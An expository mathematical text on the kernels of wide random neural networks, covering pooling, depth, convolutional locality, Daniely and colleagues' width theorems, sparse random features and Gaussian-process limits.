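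A global average-pooling layer takes the mean of each channel over all positions, and the output weights act on that mean. The kernel then includes the similarity between every position in one input and every position in the other. With shared weights, a pattern in one input can therefore match the same pattern at a different position in the other.

The effect can be large even with four coordinates. Compare $y=(1,1,-1,-1)$ with $-y=(-1,-1,1,1)$, using shared windows of width 2 and a linear output straight after them. The two inputs disagree at every coordinate, so each window has an average of $-1$, and without pooling their similarity is $\hat\sigma(-1)=0$. But the windows of $y$ are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and those of $-y$ are $(-1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Of the nine pairs of windows, two match perfectly, four have an average product of 0, and three are opposites. Applying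 the ReLU's dual and averaging gives

$$\frac{2\cdot1+4\cdot0.318+3\cdot0}{9}\approx0.364.$$

The same calculation for $y$ with itself gives 0.475, so the normalised similarity is about 0.77. Pooling makes two opposite inputs similar because both contain a pair of 1s and a pair of $-1$s.

Such a kernel takes a lot of computation. For an image with $32\times32$ pixels, the recursion must track about a million pairs of positions for each pair of images, instead of about a thousand matching positions. Novak and colleagues avoid this by drawing many random networks of finite width, running them on the data and averaging the products of their outputs. This method is a version of Rahimi and Recht's random features and needs no formula for the kernel.

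Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neurons' outputs, has no dual activation in the sense used here. The maximum depends on several correlated Gaussians, so the expected product for two inputs is not a function of a single correlation. Daniely and colleagues left max-pooling and recursive networks as open questions. Martens and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by replacing pooling layers with roughly equivalent alternatives.

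An attention layer, the main component of today's language models, uses the input to calculate how much weight each position gets. The recursion assumes random weights that do not depend on the input, so it does not apply directly to attention layers. Batch normalisation breaks a different assumption because it rescales each neuron using the other examples in the batch. According to Novak and colleagues, Yang showed in 2019 that wide random networks with either component still converge to a Gaussian process, under slightly different conditions on the activation function. The same framework covers LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reuses its weights at every time step.

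## Proofs about which functions the architecture favours

In the four-coordinate example, the skeleton with windows gave neighbouring matches more weight than scattered ones. The functions' norms show which ones this makes easier to learn, because the number of examples needed for the kernel guarantee grows with the squared norm. Daniely and colleagues calculate the norms node by node. The averaging at each node allows sums of functions, and the dual activation allows products.

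### Sums and products

The space of an input node contains only linear functions of its coordinate, $f(x)=\langle w,x^i\rangle$, with norm $\|w\|$. Suppose a node receives $m$ such nodes, or $m$ nodes of any other kind. The space of the averaged kernel, the "direct average", consists of all functions $f=(f_1+\dots+f_m)/m$ with one $f_i$ from each incoming space. Its norm is

$$\|f\|^2=\min\ \frac{\|f_1\|^2+\dots+\|f_m\|^2}{m},$$

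where the minimum is over all ways to write $f$ as such an average.

For example, let the inputs be $m$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The average of the coordinates has squared norm 1. A single coordinate $x_1$ is the average of $m x_1$ and $m-1$ zeros, so its squared norm is $m^2/m=m$. A function that uses only one of the $m$ incoming nodes has its squared norm multiplied by $m$.

Now write the dual activation as $\hat\sigma(\rho)=\sum_k b_k\rho^k$, where $b_k$ is the square of the activation's $k$-th Hermite coefficient. Applying it gives the "extension" of the averaged space. This contains products of $k$ functions for every $k$ with $b_k>0$, together with sums of such products and their limits. The norm of a product satisfies

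$$\|g_1g_2\cdots g_k\|\ \le\ \frac{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\cdots\|g_k\|}{\sqrt{b_k}},$$

because the new features include $\sqrt{b_k}$ times every product of $k$ old ones. Products of many functions are therefore expensive if the dual has small coefficients at high powers. The ReLU is like this: $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ add up to 0.977, which leaves 0.023 for all higher powers.

### Products of coordinates in a fully connected layer

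For a single fully connected layer whose input has $n$ coordinates, each $\pm1$, every coordinate has squared norm $n$ after the averaging. By the bound above, the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_k$ therefore has squared norm at most $n^k/b_k$.

The true value is smaller, because the same product appears among the features $k!$ times, once for each order of its factors. Each copy has the form $\sqrt{b_k/n^k}\;x_1x_2\cdots x_k$. If every copy gets the same weight $w$, the sum equals the target when $k!\,w\sqrt{b_k/n^k}=1$. The squared length of the weight vector is then

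$$k!\,w^2=\frac{n^k}{k!\,b_k}.$$

Higher powers lower this a little further, because $x_3^2=1$ makes $x_1x_2x_3^2$ equal to $x_1x_2$. For the values below, the correction is at most about 5%.

| Product of | One ReLU layer | One ReLU layer with biases ($\beta=0.1$) | Two ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coordinate | 200 | 209 | 332 |
| 2 coordinates | 31,400 | 38,600 | 36,200 |
| 3 coordinates | not in the space | 42 million | 5.7 million |
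| 4 coordinates | 314 million | 458 million | 262 million |

The table gives squared norms for $n=100$. Multiplying a squared norm by $(L/\epsilon)^2$ gives the sample size in the kernel guarantee. With the hinge loss and $\epsilon=0.1$, that factor is 100, so the sample size for a product of two coordinates is about 3 million.

This is only an upper bound on what the learner needs, but the requirement does grow with $n$. *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (Misiakiewicz and Mei, 2021) states a matching result for large $n$ and inputs drawn uniformly from $\{-1,1\}^n$. Under a technical condition on the kernel, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the norm) with well over $n^s$ but far fewer than $n^{s+1}$ examples learns the part of the target with degree up to $s$, and nothing of higher degree.

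The gap in the first column arises because the ReLU's dual has no odd powers above the first. A product of three different coordinates can only come from a third, fifth or higher odd power, so it isn't in the space. Biases fix this by shifting the argument of the dual, since the expansion of $\hat\sigma((1-\beta)\rho+\beta)$ has a positive coefficient at $\rho^3$. A second layer also fixes it, because $\hat\sigma(\hat\sigma(\rho))$ has positive coefficients at all powers.

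### What depth adds to fully connected layers

Two consecutive fully connected layers have the same kernel as one layer with the composed dual. For two ReLU layers, that dual starts

$$\hat\sigma(\hat\sigma(\rho))=0.494+0.302\rho+0.138\rho^2+0.029\rho^3+0.016\rho^4+\dots$$

Taking square roots gives the activation for the single layer:

$$0.703+0.549\,h_1(z)+0.371\,h_2(z)+0.171\,h_3(z)+0.126\,h_4(z)+\dots$$

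Merging layers this way requires the first layer's kernel to depend on only one number, the average over all coordinates. It doesn't work if the first layer has windows, because the second layer then combines several different averages.

Bietti and Bach (2020) proved in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that adding fully connected layers to a ReLU network hardly changes its kernel space. They assume that inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Functions on the sphere can be built from spherical harmonics, the sphere's version of sine waves, whose degree $k$ acts as a frequency. The kernel has an eigenvalue $\mu_k$ for each degree, and a harmonic with mean square 1 has squared norm $1/\mu_k$ in the kernel space. The faster $\mu_k$ falls as $k$ grows, the smoother a function must be to have a finite norm.

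Bietti and Bach show that the rate of this fall depends on how the kernel behaves when two inputs nearly coincide or are nearly opposite. Near coincidence, the ReLU's dual is

$$\hat\sigma(1-t)=1-t+c\,t^{3/2}+\dots,\qquad c=\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}.$$

The power $t^{3/2}$ is the first one that isn't a whole number, and it makes $\mu_k$ fall like $k^{-d-2}$. Applying the dual again gives

$$\hat\sigma(\hat\sigma(1-t))=1-t+2c\,t^{3/2}+\dots$$

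The constant has doubled, but the exponent is the same. $\mu_k$ still falls like $k^{-d-2}$ however many layers one adds, so the deep and shallow spaces contain the same functions, apart from the odd degrees that a single layer without biases lacks. The same argument works for the neural tangent kernel, which describes training all the layers of a very wide network. Its eigenvalues fall like $k^{-d}$ at any depth.

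This result concerns high frequencies at a fixed depth. The constants change with depth, and the kernel degenerates in a very deep network. But depth also made little difference on real images, which are not distributed uniformly on a sphere. Using ridge regression with 50,000 training images of handwritten digits (MNIST), Bietti and Bach measured 98.60% accuracy for the conjugate kernel with one hidden layer and 98.65–98.67% with two to four. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 90.75% and 90.87–90.89%.

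Step activations are an exception. Their dual is $1-c'\sqrt t+\dots$ when the two inputs nearly coincide, and composing it with itself at each added layer turns $\sqrt t$ into $t^{1/4}$, then $t^{1/8}$. The eigenvalues therefore fall more slowly with each layer, and the space gains rougher functions. However, the step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train the hidden layers. Infinitely differentiable activations, by contrast, give kernels whose spaces contain only very smooth functions. *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels* (2020) uses the coefficients of a kernel's power series to distinguish eigenvalues that fall polynomially, geometrically or even faster. The eigenvalues of deep ReLU kernels fall polynomially.

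There is also a simple limit on what any fully connected skeleton can do, whatever its depth or activations. Its kernel does not depend on the order of the coordinates, so all products of $k$ coordinates have the same squared norm, say $C_k$. For $\pm1$ inputs, the kernel is then

$$\kappa(x,y)=\sum_S \frac{1}{C_{|S|}}\,x_S\,y_S,$$

where $x_S$ is the product of the coordinates in the set $S$. (Sets whose product isn't in the space drop out of the sum.) With $y=x$, every $x_Sy_S$ equals 1, and normalisation means that the terms $1/C_{|S|}$ add up to 1. There are $\binom nk$ sets of size $k$, so $C_k\ge\binom nk$. With 100 coordinates, a product of two costs at least 4,950, a product of three at least 161,700 and a product of four at least 3.9 million. The only way to get below this is to stop treating all sets of coordinates alike.

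### What windows change

Daniely and colleagues compare a fully connected ReLU layer with a skeleton that has windows of width $q=(\log n)^{0.999}$, moved one coordinate at a time, followed by a fully connected node. They allow functions of norm up to $n^{1.001}$. For the fully connected layer, these functions include products of one or two coordinates but not products of three or more, which no other activation would bring within the bound.

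Under the skeleton with windows, the same norm allows any $\pm1$-valued function of the $q$ adjacent coordinates in a window, however complicated, as long as its value stays the same when all their signs flip. It also allows a sum of $n$ such functions, one for each window.

The direct average is the reason. The norm of a product within a window depends on $q$ instead of $n$, and $q$ is so small that even the largest norm of a function of $q$ coordinates grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Adding up one such function from each of about $n$ windows multiplies the norm by about $n$, so the total stays below $n^{1.001}$. The condition on the signs is there because the ReLU's dual lacks the higher odd powers.

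The comparison is about growth rates, not practical sizes. Even the product of two coordinates, with norm $\sqrt\pi\,n$, is below $n^{1.001}$ only if $n$ exceeds about $10^{248}$. But the same effect is easy to see at $n=100$ with a ReLU node on top of 97 windows of width 4, again moved one coordinate at a time.

The product of four adjacent coordinates has squared norm 422 in the space of its own window. Averaging over the 97 windows raises this to 41,000, and the top node raises it further to about 65,000. With the fully connected layer, it was 314 million. Some other functions have larger norms than before. For two coordinates that are far apart and away from the ends, the squared norm of the product rises from 31,400 to about 110,000, because the top node has to combine them from separate windows.

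### Examples saved by locality and pooling

Misiakiewicz and Mei work out this trade-off exactly for one convolutional layer with a linear output. The inputs are again uniform on $\{-1,1\}^n$, and the overlapping windows have width $q$ and wrap around at the ends. Each product of coordinates has an eigenvalue proportional to the number of windows that contain all its coordinates. Products of nearby coordinates fit into more windows than products of distant ones, so they are easier to learn.

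A product that doesn't fit into any window isn't in the space. For $n=30$ and $q=10$, the space has 15,361 dimensions, compared with about a billion for all functions on 30 binary coordinates. This kernel can't learn a task that depends on how two distant parts of an image relate to each other, no matter how much data there is.

For targets inside the space, the architecture greatly reduces the number of examples needed. The table shows how many examples ridge regression needs, omitting constants, to learn a polynomial of degree $\ell$ that sums the same local function over all positions. Local pooling averages over $\omega$ neighbouring positions instead of all of them.

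| Kernel | Examples needed | $n=30$, $q=10$, $\omega=5$, $\ell=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $n^\ell$ | 27,000 |
| Windows as wide as the input, global pooling | $n^{\ell-1}$ | 900 |
| Local windows, no pooling | $nq^{\ell-1}$ | 3,000 |
| Local windows, local pooling | $nq^{\ell-1}/\omega$ | 600 |
| Local windows, global pooling | $q^{\ell-1}$ | 100 |

Misiakiewicz and Mei tested these predictions on simulated data, using the sizes in the last column. For the sum of all products $x_ix_{i+1}x_{i+2}$, the five kernels ranked as predicted in how many examples they needed. When the terms were given alternating signs, the two kernels without pooling did just as well as before, local pooling did worse, and the two kernels with global pooling could not fit the function. Global pooling allows only functions that stay the same when the input shifts, and this function changes sign.

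Pooling saves a factor of at most $n$ here, regardless of the degree $\ell$. Windows save a factor of $(n/q)^{\ell-1}$, which grows with the degree, so locality, more than pooling, makes high-degree functions practical to learn.

One layer of windows can't represent interactions between distant patches, but more layers can. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (Bietti, 2021) studies kernels with two or three convolution and pooling layers. The functions in their spaces are sums of interaction terms between patches, and pooling lowers a function's norm when its terms at different positions are similar. This description holds for any data distribution. Depth also improved these kernels' accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Misiakiewicz and Mei quote Bietti's accuracies as 80.9% with one layer and 88.2% with three.

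### Deep convolutional skeletons

In *Eigenspace Restructuring*, Xiao (2021) found a rule that covers a broad family of skeletons. The rule assumes that the input consists of separate patches, each uniformly distributed on a sphere, and that the input dimension $n$ goes to infinity while the patch size and the number of connections into each node grow like powers of $n$. The activations' duals must have positive coefficients at all the relevant powers, which excludes the plain ReLU.

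The rule follows the same reasoning as the direct average. A function's squared norm grows by a factor of $m$ each time it passes up through a node with $m$ incoming nodes. For a product of functions from different patches, these factors accumulate along all the paths from those patches to the output. If two paths join at a node, the product can form there, and only one path contributes factors from then on. The product's squared norm therefore depends on the smallest tree that connects the patches to the output, and on the degree of the function within the patches.

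Suppose a network's input is 256 numbers, in 64 patches of four, and every later node combines four nodes from the layer below. Learning a function of degree 5 inside a single patch takes on the order of $4^8$ examples, or about 65,000, with a factor of $4^5$ for the degree and $4^3$ for the three steps up to the output. A product of two numbers from patches whose paths meet only at the output also takes about $4^8$, because each number contributes a factor of $4\cdot4^3$. This network therefore needs similar numbers of examples to learn a complicated local function and a simple long-range one. A fully connected network would still need about $256^2=4^8$ examples for the long-range product, but about $256^5$, or a trillion, for the function of degree 5.

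Xiao tested this at $n=256$ with about 328,000 random training inputs. The target was a sum of eight functions of different degrees and ranges. The fully connected network and its kernels learned only the functions of degree 1 and 2. The kernels of the deep convolutional network made good progress on a local function of degree 5, and a network of practical width, trained by stochastic gradient descent, learned it completely.

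However, the kernels and the trained network didn't always learn functions in the same order. The deep convolutional kernels learned a long-range function of degree 2 before the local function of degree 5, while the trained network did the opposite. Xiao had not expected this and suspects that some implicit effect of the training algorithm is responsible. So even in a setting designed for the theory, the kernel predicts fairly well what a trained network can learn, but is less accurate about the order in which the network learns it.

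Xiao also proved that global pooling reduces the number of examples a network needs by a factor equal to the number of positions the pooling averages over. Pooling doesn't reduce training time when data are unlimited, so a network without it may then be preferable because it can represent more functions.

Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, keep the input dimension fixed and study how quickly the error falls as the number of examples $N$ grows. Their networks have ReLU activations, non-overlapping patches and no pooling, and they again assume that each patch is uniformly distributed on a sphere. The error falls at least as fast as $N^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ depends mainly on the size of the input region that affects the target function.

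Suppose the input has 100 patches of two numbers each, and the target depends on only two adjacent patches that share a node in the skeleton. If the target has two derivatives of finite mean square, the bound for the deep convolutional conjugate kernel has $\beta\approx0.45$. Cutting the error bound by a factor of 10 then takes about 160 times as many examples. For a fully connected kernel, $\beta$ is about 0.04, and the same improvement takes $10^{26}$ times as many.

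Unlike a single layer of windows, the deep kernel can also approximate functions of the whole input, so nobody has to know the size of the relevant region in advance. The advantage disappears if the relevant patches are far apart, because the region that contains them is then large. The proof of this bound requires a well-chosen penalty on the norm. For the case without a penalty, Cagnetta and colleagues rely on a heuristic from statistical physics, which agreed closely with their simulations, including some with overlapping patches.

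The functions that a deep convolutional network with random weights computes are hard to learn, even for a deep convolutional kernel. Cagnetta and colleagues show that when the network is very wide, no method can learn its output with an error that falls faster than $N^{-3/D}$, where $D$ is the effective dimension of the whole input. With 100 patches of two numbers each, $D=100$ and the bound is $N^{-0.03}$. Although the network has a hierarchical structure, its output depends on all the patches in a complicated way.

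Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that random networks are poor models of real tasks, which people can evidently learn from a feasible amount of data. A more realistic target might combine a few simple summaries of neighbouring regions, then combine the results at a larger scale. Their preliminary calculations suggest that a convolutional kernel can't learn such targets efficiently either, at least if the functions at each step are random.

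*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the work on local targets, studies this kind of structure using data from simple random grammars, where larger features consist of smaller ones. Here the learners are diffusion models rather than kernels. Diffusion models generate new data by removing noise step by step, and the number of examples they need to learn the grammar grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data.

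## Proofs that a finite random network approximates the kernel

The norms in the kernel space describe a random network only if the network's own kernel is close to the skeleton's. Daniely and colleagues prove that it is close when the network is wide enough, and they calculate the width required. Their Theorems 2 and 3 compare the values of the two kernels, and Theorems 4 and 5 compare the functions in the two kernel spaces.

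### The four theorems

Let $\kappa_{\mathcal S}$ be the kernel of a skeleton with depth $D$ and $|\mathcal S|$ non-input nodes, and let $\kappa_w$ be the empirical kernel of a random network of width $r$. Call an activation $C$-bounded if, after normalisation, the function and its first two derivatives never exceed $C$ in absolute value. Theorem 2 covers these activations. If

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{(4C^4)^{D+1}\,\log(8|\mathcal S|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

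then for any given pair of inputs, $|\kappa_w(x,x')-\kappa_{\mathcal S}(x,x')|\le\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Theorem 3 gives the same guarantee for the ReLU, with a width of order

$$\frac{D^2\log(|\mathcal S|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

as long as $\epsilon$ is at most about $1/D$.

Both theorems apply to a single pair of inputs, chosen before the weights are drawn. Covering many pairs requires only a modest increase in width, because $\delta$ appears only inside the logarithm. A training set of 50,000 examples has about 1.25 billion pairs. With five nodes and $\delta=0.01$, covering all of them raises the logarithm in Theorem 2 from 8.3 to 29.2, so the network has to be 3.5 times as wide.

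Theorems 4 and 5 are about what one can do with the last layer. A function in the space of $\kappa_w$ is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and its norm measures the size of the weights. Fix an $L$-Lipschitz loss and a distribution of labelled examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function of norm at most $R$ in either space has a counterpart in the other space whose norm is at most $\sqrt2R$ and whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Apart from logarithms, the required width is of order

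$$\frac{L^4R^4\,(4C^4)^{D+1}}{\epsilon^4}\ \text{ for $C$-bounded activations,}\qquad \frac{L^4R^4D^2}{\epsilon^4}\ \text{ for the ReLU.}$$

For the ReLU, the logarithm includes the number of distinct examples that can occur. A colour image with $32\times32$ pixels takes 24,576 bits, so the logarithm can reach about 17,000.

The theorems show that the last layer can approximate any function with a small norm in the kernel space. They also show that a last layer with moderate weights cannot do much better than the kernel space, so a wide random network with only its last layer trained cannot learn what the kernel cannot learn.

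### How errors build up over the layers

Theorems 2 and 3 follow from the more general Theorem 14. Its proof fixes two inputs and tracks three numbers through the skeleton: the mean square of a node's outputs on each input, and the average product of its outputs on the two inputs. At every node, these numbers can be wrong for two reasons.

One source of error is sampling noise. With the layers below held fixed, the $r$ neurons of a node are independent, so the average product is a mean of $r$ independent terms. For a $C$-bounded activation, each term is between $-C^2$ and $C^2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average differs from its expected value by $\eta$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-r\eta^2/2C^4)$.

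The other is inherited error. The expected value depends on the variances and the covariance of the pre-activations, which are slightly off because the layers below are also finite. Suppose that an error of size $e$ in those numbers changes the expected product by at most $\beta e$. Averaging over the incoming nodes never increases the largest error, so the error after $D$ layers is at most

$$\eta\,(1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots+\beta^{D-1})=\eta B_D.$$

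To keep this below $\epsilon$, set $\eta=\epsilon/B_D$. Each node then fails with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal S|$, and adding up these probabilities over all nodes gives at most $\delta$. The width this requires is

$$r\ge\frac{2\alpha^2B_D^2\log(8|\mathcal S|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\alpha$ describes the size of the sampling noise and equals $C^2$ for a $C$-bounded activation.

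The difference between the two kinds of activation comes from $\beta$. For a smooth activation, the derivative of $\mathbb E\,\sigma(X)\sigma(Y)$ with respect to the covariance is $\mathbb E\,\sigma'(X)\sigma'(Y)$. The derivative with respect to the variance of $X$ is $\tfrac12\mathbb E\,\sigma''(X)\sigma(Y)$, and the one for $Y$ is symmetric. If we know only that each factor is at most $C$, the three derivatives add up to at most $2C^2$. This is greater than 1, so the error bound grows by a factor of up to $2C^2$ at each layer. $B_D$ therefore grows like $(2C^2)^D$, and its square gives the exponential in Theorem 2.

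For the ReLU, Daniely and colleagues calculate the derivatives exactly. When both variances are 1 and the correlation is $\rho$, their absolute values add up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\pi}+1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}.$$

This rises from 0 at $\rho=-1$ to 1 at $\rho=1$, so $\beta$ is 1, apart from a small correction when the variances are slightly off. Errors from different layers then add instead of multiplying, and $B_D$ is about $D$. Each layer may contribute an error of only $\epsilon/D$, which requires a width of order $D^2/\epsilon^2$. The condition that $\epsilon$ is at most about $1/D$ keeps the small corrections from compounding. Since ReLU outputs have no upper limit, the proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a similar one for variables that are very rarely large.

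### Numbers for tanh

For a standard Gaussian input, the mean square of $\tanh$ is 0.394. The normalised activation is therefore $1.59\tanh(z)$, which gives $C=1.59$ and $4C^4=25.7$. The table shows the widths for a chain of fully connected tanh layers, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$.

| Depth | Theorem 2 | Theorem 14, $\beta=2C^2=5.07$ | Theorem 14, $\beta=1.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440,000 | 8,600 | 8,600 |
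| 2 | 13 million | 350,000 | 79,000 |
| 5 | 240 billion | 7 billion | 7 million |

At depth 5, Theorem 2 requires 240 billion neurons in every layer. Some of this width comes from rounding up to get a simple formula, since Theorem 14 gives 7 billion directly. Much of the rest comes from the crude value of $\beta$. For tanh with variances near 1, the three derivatives add up to at most about 1.9, which would reduce the width to roughly 7 million.

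Even that is far more than necessary in the simplest case, where both inputs are the same and the kernel value is the mean square of the outputs. Because tanh flattens out, a small excess in the mean square of one tanh layer shrinks to about 0.46 times its size in the next, so the errors don't accumulate. To leading order in $1/r$, a width of about 530 keeps the mean square within 0.1 of its limit with 99% probability at depth 5 or more.

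A ReLU passes the whole error on. In a chain of ReLU layers, each layer multiplies the mean square by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/r$, so after $D$ layers the variance is exactly

$$\Big(1+\frac5r\Big)^D-1\ \approx\ \frac{5D}{r}.$$

At depth 5, the same accuracy requires a width of about 17,000. So for a single input, the tanh network needs less width than the ReLU network, the opposite of what we would expect from the theorems. The exponential in Theorem 2 reflects the proof technique more than the behaviour of tanh networks. Daniely and colleagues conjectured that many other activations approximate their kernels well in deep networks, as the ReLU does. They left open whether the dependence on depth could be polynomial.

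The kernel of a ReLU network distinguishes less between inputs as depth grows. After 50 fully connected layers, perpendicular inputs have a similarity of about 0.99, compared with 1 for identical inputs. An error of 0.01 in the kernel values is about as large as this difference in similarity, so a useful approximation at this depth needs a much smaller $\epsilon$ in the theorem and a much wider network.

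### From kernel values to functions

Lemma 17 in the paper shows that two kernels with nearly equal values have spaces that contain similar functions. Suppose that, for each pair of inputs, the values of $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ agree to within $\tau$ except with a small probability. Given a function $f_1$ of norm at most $M$ in the space of $\kappa_1$, the lemma constructs a matching function in the space of $\kappa_2$ as follows.

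1. Draw about $1/\tau$ examples. By a standard generalisation bound, the average loss on this sample is within about $\sqrt\tau LM$ of the expected loss, for all functions of norm up to $M$ in the first space and $\sqrt2M$ in the second.
2. Replace $f_1$ by a weighted sum $\sum_i\alpha_i\kappa_1(x_i,\cdot)$ over the sample. Stochastic gradient descent, started at zero, finds such a sum within about $1/\tau$ small steps. Its norm is at most $M$, its predictions on the sample differ from those of $f_1$ by at most $\sqrt\tau M$ on average, and its coefficients satisfy $\sum_i|\alpha_i|\le M/\sqrt\tau$.
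3. Keep the coefficients and change the kernel, which gives $f_2=\sum_i\alpha_i\kappa_2(x_i,\cdot)$.

Changing the kernel alters each prediction on the sample by at most $\tau\sum_i|\alpha_i|\le\sqrt\tau M$. It alters the squared norm, $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\kappa(x_i,x_j)$, by at most $\tau(\sum_i|\alpha_i|)^2\le M^2$. The new squared norm is therefore at most $2M^2$, which is why the theorems have a factor of $\sqrt2$.

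The generalisation bound enters twice, once for each function, so the total increase in expected loss is at most $4\sqrt\tau LM$. To make this equal to $\epsilon$, the kernel values must agree to within

$$\tau=\frac{\epsilon^2}{16L^2M^2}.$$

Theorems 2 and 3 require a width proportional to $1/\tau^2$, which equals $256\,L^4M^4/\epsilon^4$. With $L=1$, a norm of $M=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this factor is about 26 billion. For kernel values accurate to 0.1, it is 100.

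The fourth powers arise because the proof allows for the worst case, in which the errors in the kernel values all line up with the signs of the coefficients. Errors from random weights would partly cancel. Daniely and colleagues describe the growth as "rather large" and leave better bounds to future work.

### Is this just the law of large numbers?

One reviewer of Daniely and colleagues' submission to the 2016 NIPS conference found the kernel theorems unsurprising because they amount to "a kind of 'law of large number'", and said the authors had confirmed this reading. The reviewer regarded the function theorems as "advanced corollaries".

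The reviewer was right about the mechanism, since the empirical kernel is an average over many random neurons. But the law of large numbers alone only gives a limit for a fixed network depth. Whether a 20-layer network needs a thousand neurons per layer or too many to build depends on how errors pass from one layer to the next, which the law doesn't bound. Theorem 3 proves that polynomial width is enough for ReLU networks with any skeleton. The function theorems also show that a bounded last layer can express about as much as the kernel space and not much more, which doesn't follow immediately from convergence of the kernel values.

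The reviewer also objected to the paper's statement that training the last layer is essentially equivalent to learning with the kernel. Kernel methods usually penalise the norm, the reviewer pointed out, while neural networks usually minimise only the loss, so a theorem about functions of bounded norm may not apply. This is a fair restriction on Theorems 4 and 5. However, the short proof in the background section showed that stochastic gradient descent on the last layer competes with every function of bounded norm, even without a penalty, when it starts from zero and uses a suitable step size and one fresh example per step. The equivalence holds for that procedure, but not for every way of minimising the training loss.

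### Sparse random features

If the aim is only to approximate the kernel, some random features take less computation than the neurons of a deep network. In *Random Features for Compositional Kernels*, Daniely, Frostig and colleagues (2017) draw features directly from the kernel's recursion. As in the branching process described earlier, they treat the coefficients $b_k$ of a normalised dual activation, $\hat\sigma(\rho)=\sum_k b_k\rho^k$, as probabilities.

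The procedure for drawing one feature starts at the skeleton's output node and picks a number $k$ with probability $b_k$. It then chooses $k$ of the incoming nodes at random, with repetition allowed, draws a feature for each of them in the same way, and multiplies the results. At an input node, it stops and returns a simple feature of that node's coordinate, which is the coordinate itself if its value is $\pm1$.

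With a single ReLU node, the feature is the constant 1 with probability 0.318, one coordinate with probability 0.5, and a product of two coordinates with probability 0.159. The expected product of a feature's values on two inputs is exactly $\sum_kb_k\rho^k=\hat\sigma(\rho)$, where $b_k$ is the probability that the feature is a product of $k$ coordinates and $\rho$ is the average product of the two inputs' corresponding coordinates. The same reasoning applies at every further node.

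These features are also sparse. In a layered skeleton with the same activation everywhere, the expected number of factors is $\hat\sigma'(1)^D$. For the ReLU, $\hat\sigma'(1)=1$, so a feature involves one input coordinate on average at any depth, whereas a feature of Rahimi and Recht's type involves all of them.

Each feature is an independent draw, so no error accumulates over the layers. If no feature exceeds $K$ in absolute value, then

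$$q\ge\frac{2K^4\log(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

features are enough for one pair of inputs. With $K=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 1,060 features at any depth.

Independence also removes the fourth powers. One can write a function $f$ in the kernel space as an average over all possible features, each with its own coefficient. Estimating that average from $q$ random features gives a mean squared error of at most $K^2\|f\|^2/q$. For a function of norm 10, an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 features. The same argument works for a network with one hidden layer of bounded neurons, since those neurons are independent. With tanh neurons, where $K=C$, the same accuracy takes about 25,000 neurons. The argument doesn't carry over directly to deeper networks, because the neurons of the last hidden layer all depend on the same random layers below.

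A bound of $K=1$ is possible for $\pm1$ coordinates and for points on a circle. For unit vectors with $d\ge3$ coordinates, *Random Features for Compositional Kernels* proves that no scheme for the inner product can achieve a $K$ below $\sqrt{d/2}$, and multiplying several such features makes the bound worse. In tests on CIFAR-10 images, the sparse features approximated both a Gaussian kernel and a deep convolutional kernel more accurately than baselines built on Rahimi and Recht's random cosines. Part of the advantage came from merging duplicate features, which left room for more distinct ones.

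### Gaussian process limits

Neal's result for one hidden layer concerned the distribution of a random network's output rather than its last hidden layer. With the hidden layers fixed and the output weights drawn from a Gaussian, the output is exactly a Gaussian process whose covariance is the empirical kernel. If the empirical kernel converges to a fixed $\kappa_{\mathcal S}$ as the network grows, the output converges to a Gaussian process with covariance $\kappa_{\mathcal S}$. Theorems 2 and 3 therefore imply a Gaussian limit for deep networks at any finite set of inputs.

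In 2018, Lee et al. and Matthews et al. explicitly studied this limit for deep fully connected networks. It lets a Bayesian condition the infinite network on data exactly, which gives predictions with error bars. Researchers often call the conjugate kernel the NNGP kernel, for "neural network Gaussian process". *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (Oliveira, Wang et al., 2025) uses both names. In its theory, a wide random network with only its last layer trained acts as an approximate random draw from the Gaussian process conditioned on the data. The paper uses such draws to decide which computationally demanding simulation to run next.

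Yang extended the limit to nearly any architecture with a framework called tensor programs. A basic program is a list of instructions of two types: multiply a vector by a random Gaussian matrix, or apply a function to the matching coordinates of several vectors. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, note that such programs can express fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers, among many others. Yang's central theorem, which they restate, is that the average over coordinates of any function of the program's vectors converges to its expected value in a Gaussian model as the width grows, if the functions involved don't change too quickly. Running the program on two inputs and averaging the product of their last hidden layers gives the kernel in this limit.

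The main difficulty is that a program may use the same matrix more than once. A recurrent network multiplies by the same matrix at every time step, so from the second step on, the vector it multiplies already depends on that matrix. The node-by-node proof needs fresh weights at every layer, so it fails here. In the Gaussian model, the outputs of different matrices are independent, while two outputs of the same matrix have a covariance equal to the average product of its two inputs. Yang proved that this rule is correct in the limit, but did not show how wide a network must be for it to hold approximately.

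### How fast finite networks approach the limit

In July 2026, *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan) proved convergence rates for such general programs. The distance between a finite network and its Gaussian limit is at most a constant times the sum of $1/\sqrt m$ over the hidden widths $m$. The same bound holds for the error in the kernel values. The activations must be Lipschitz, so the result covers the ReLU and tanh but not the step function.

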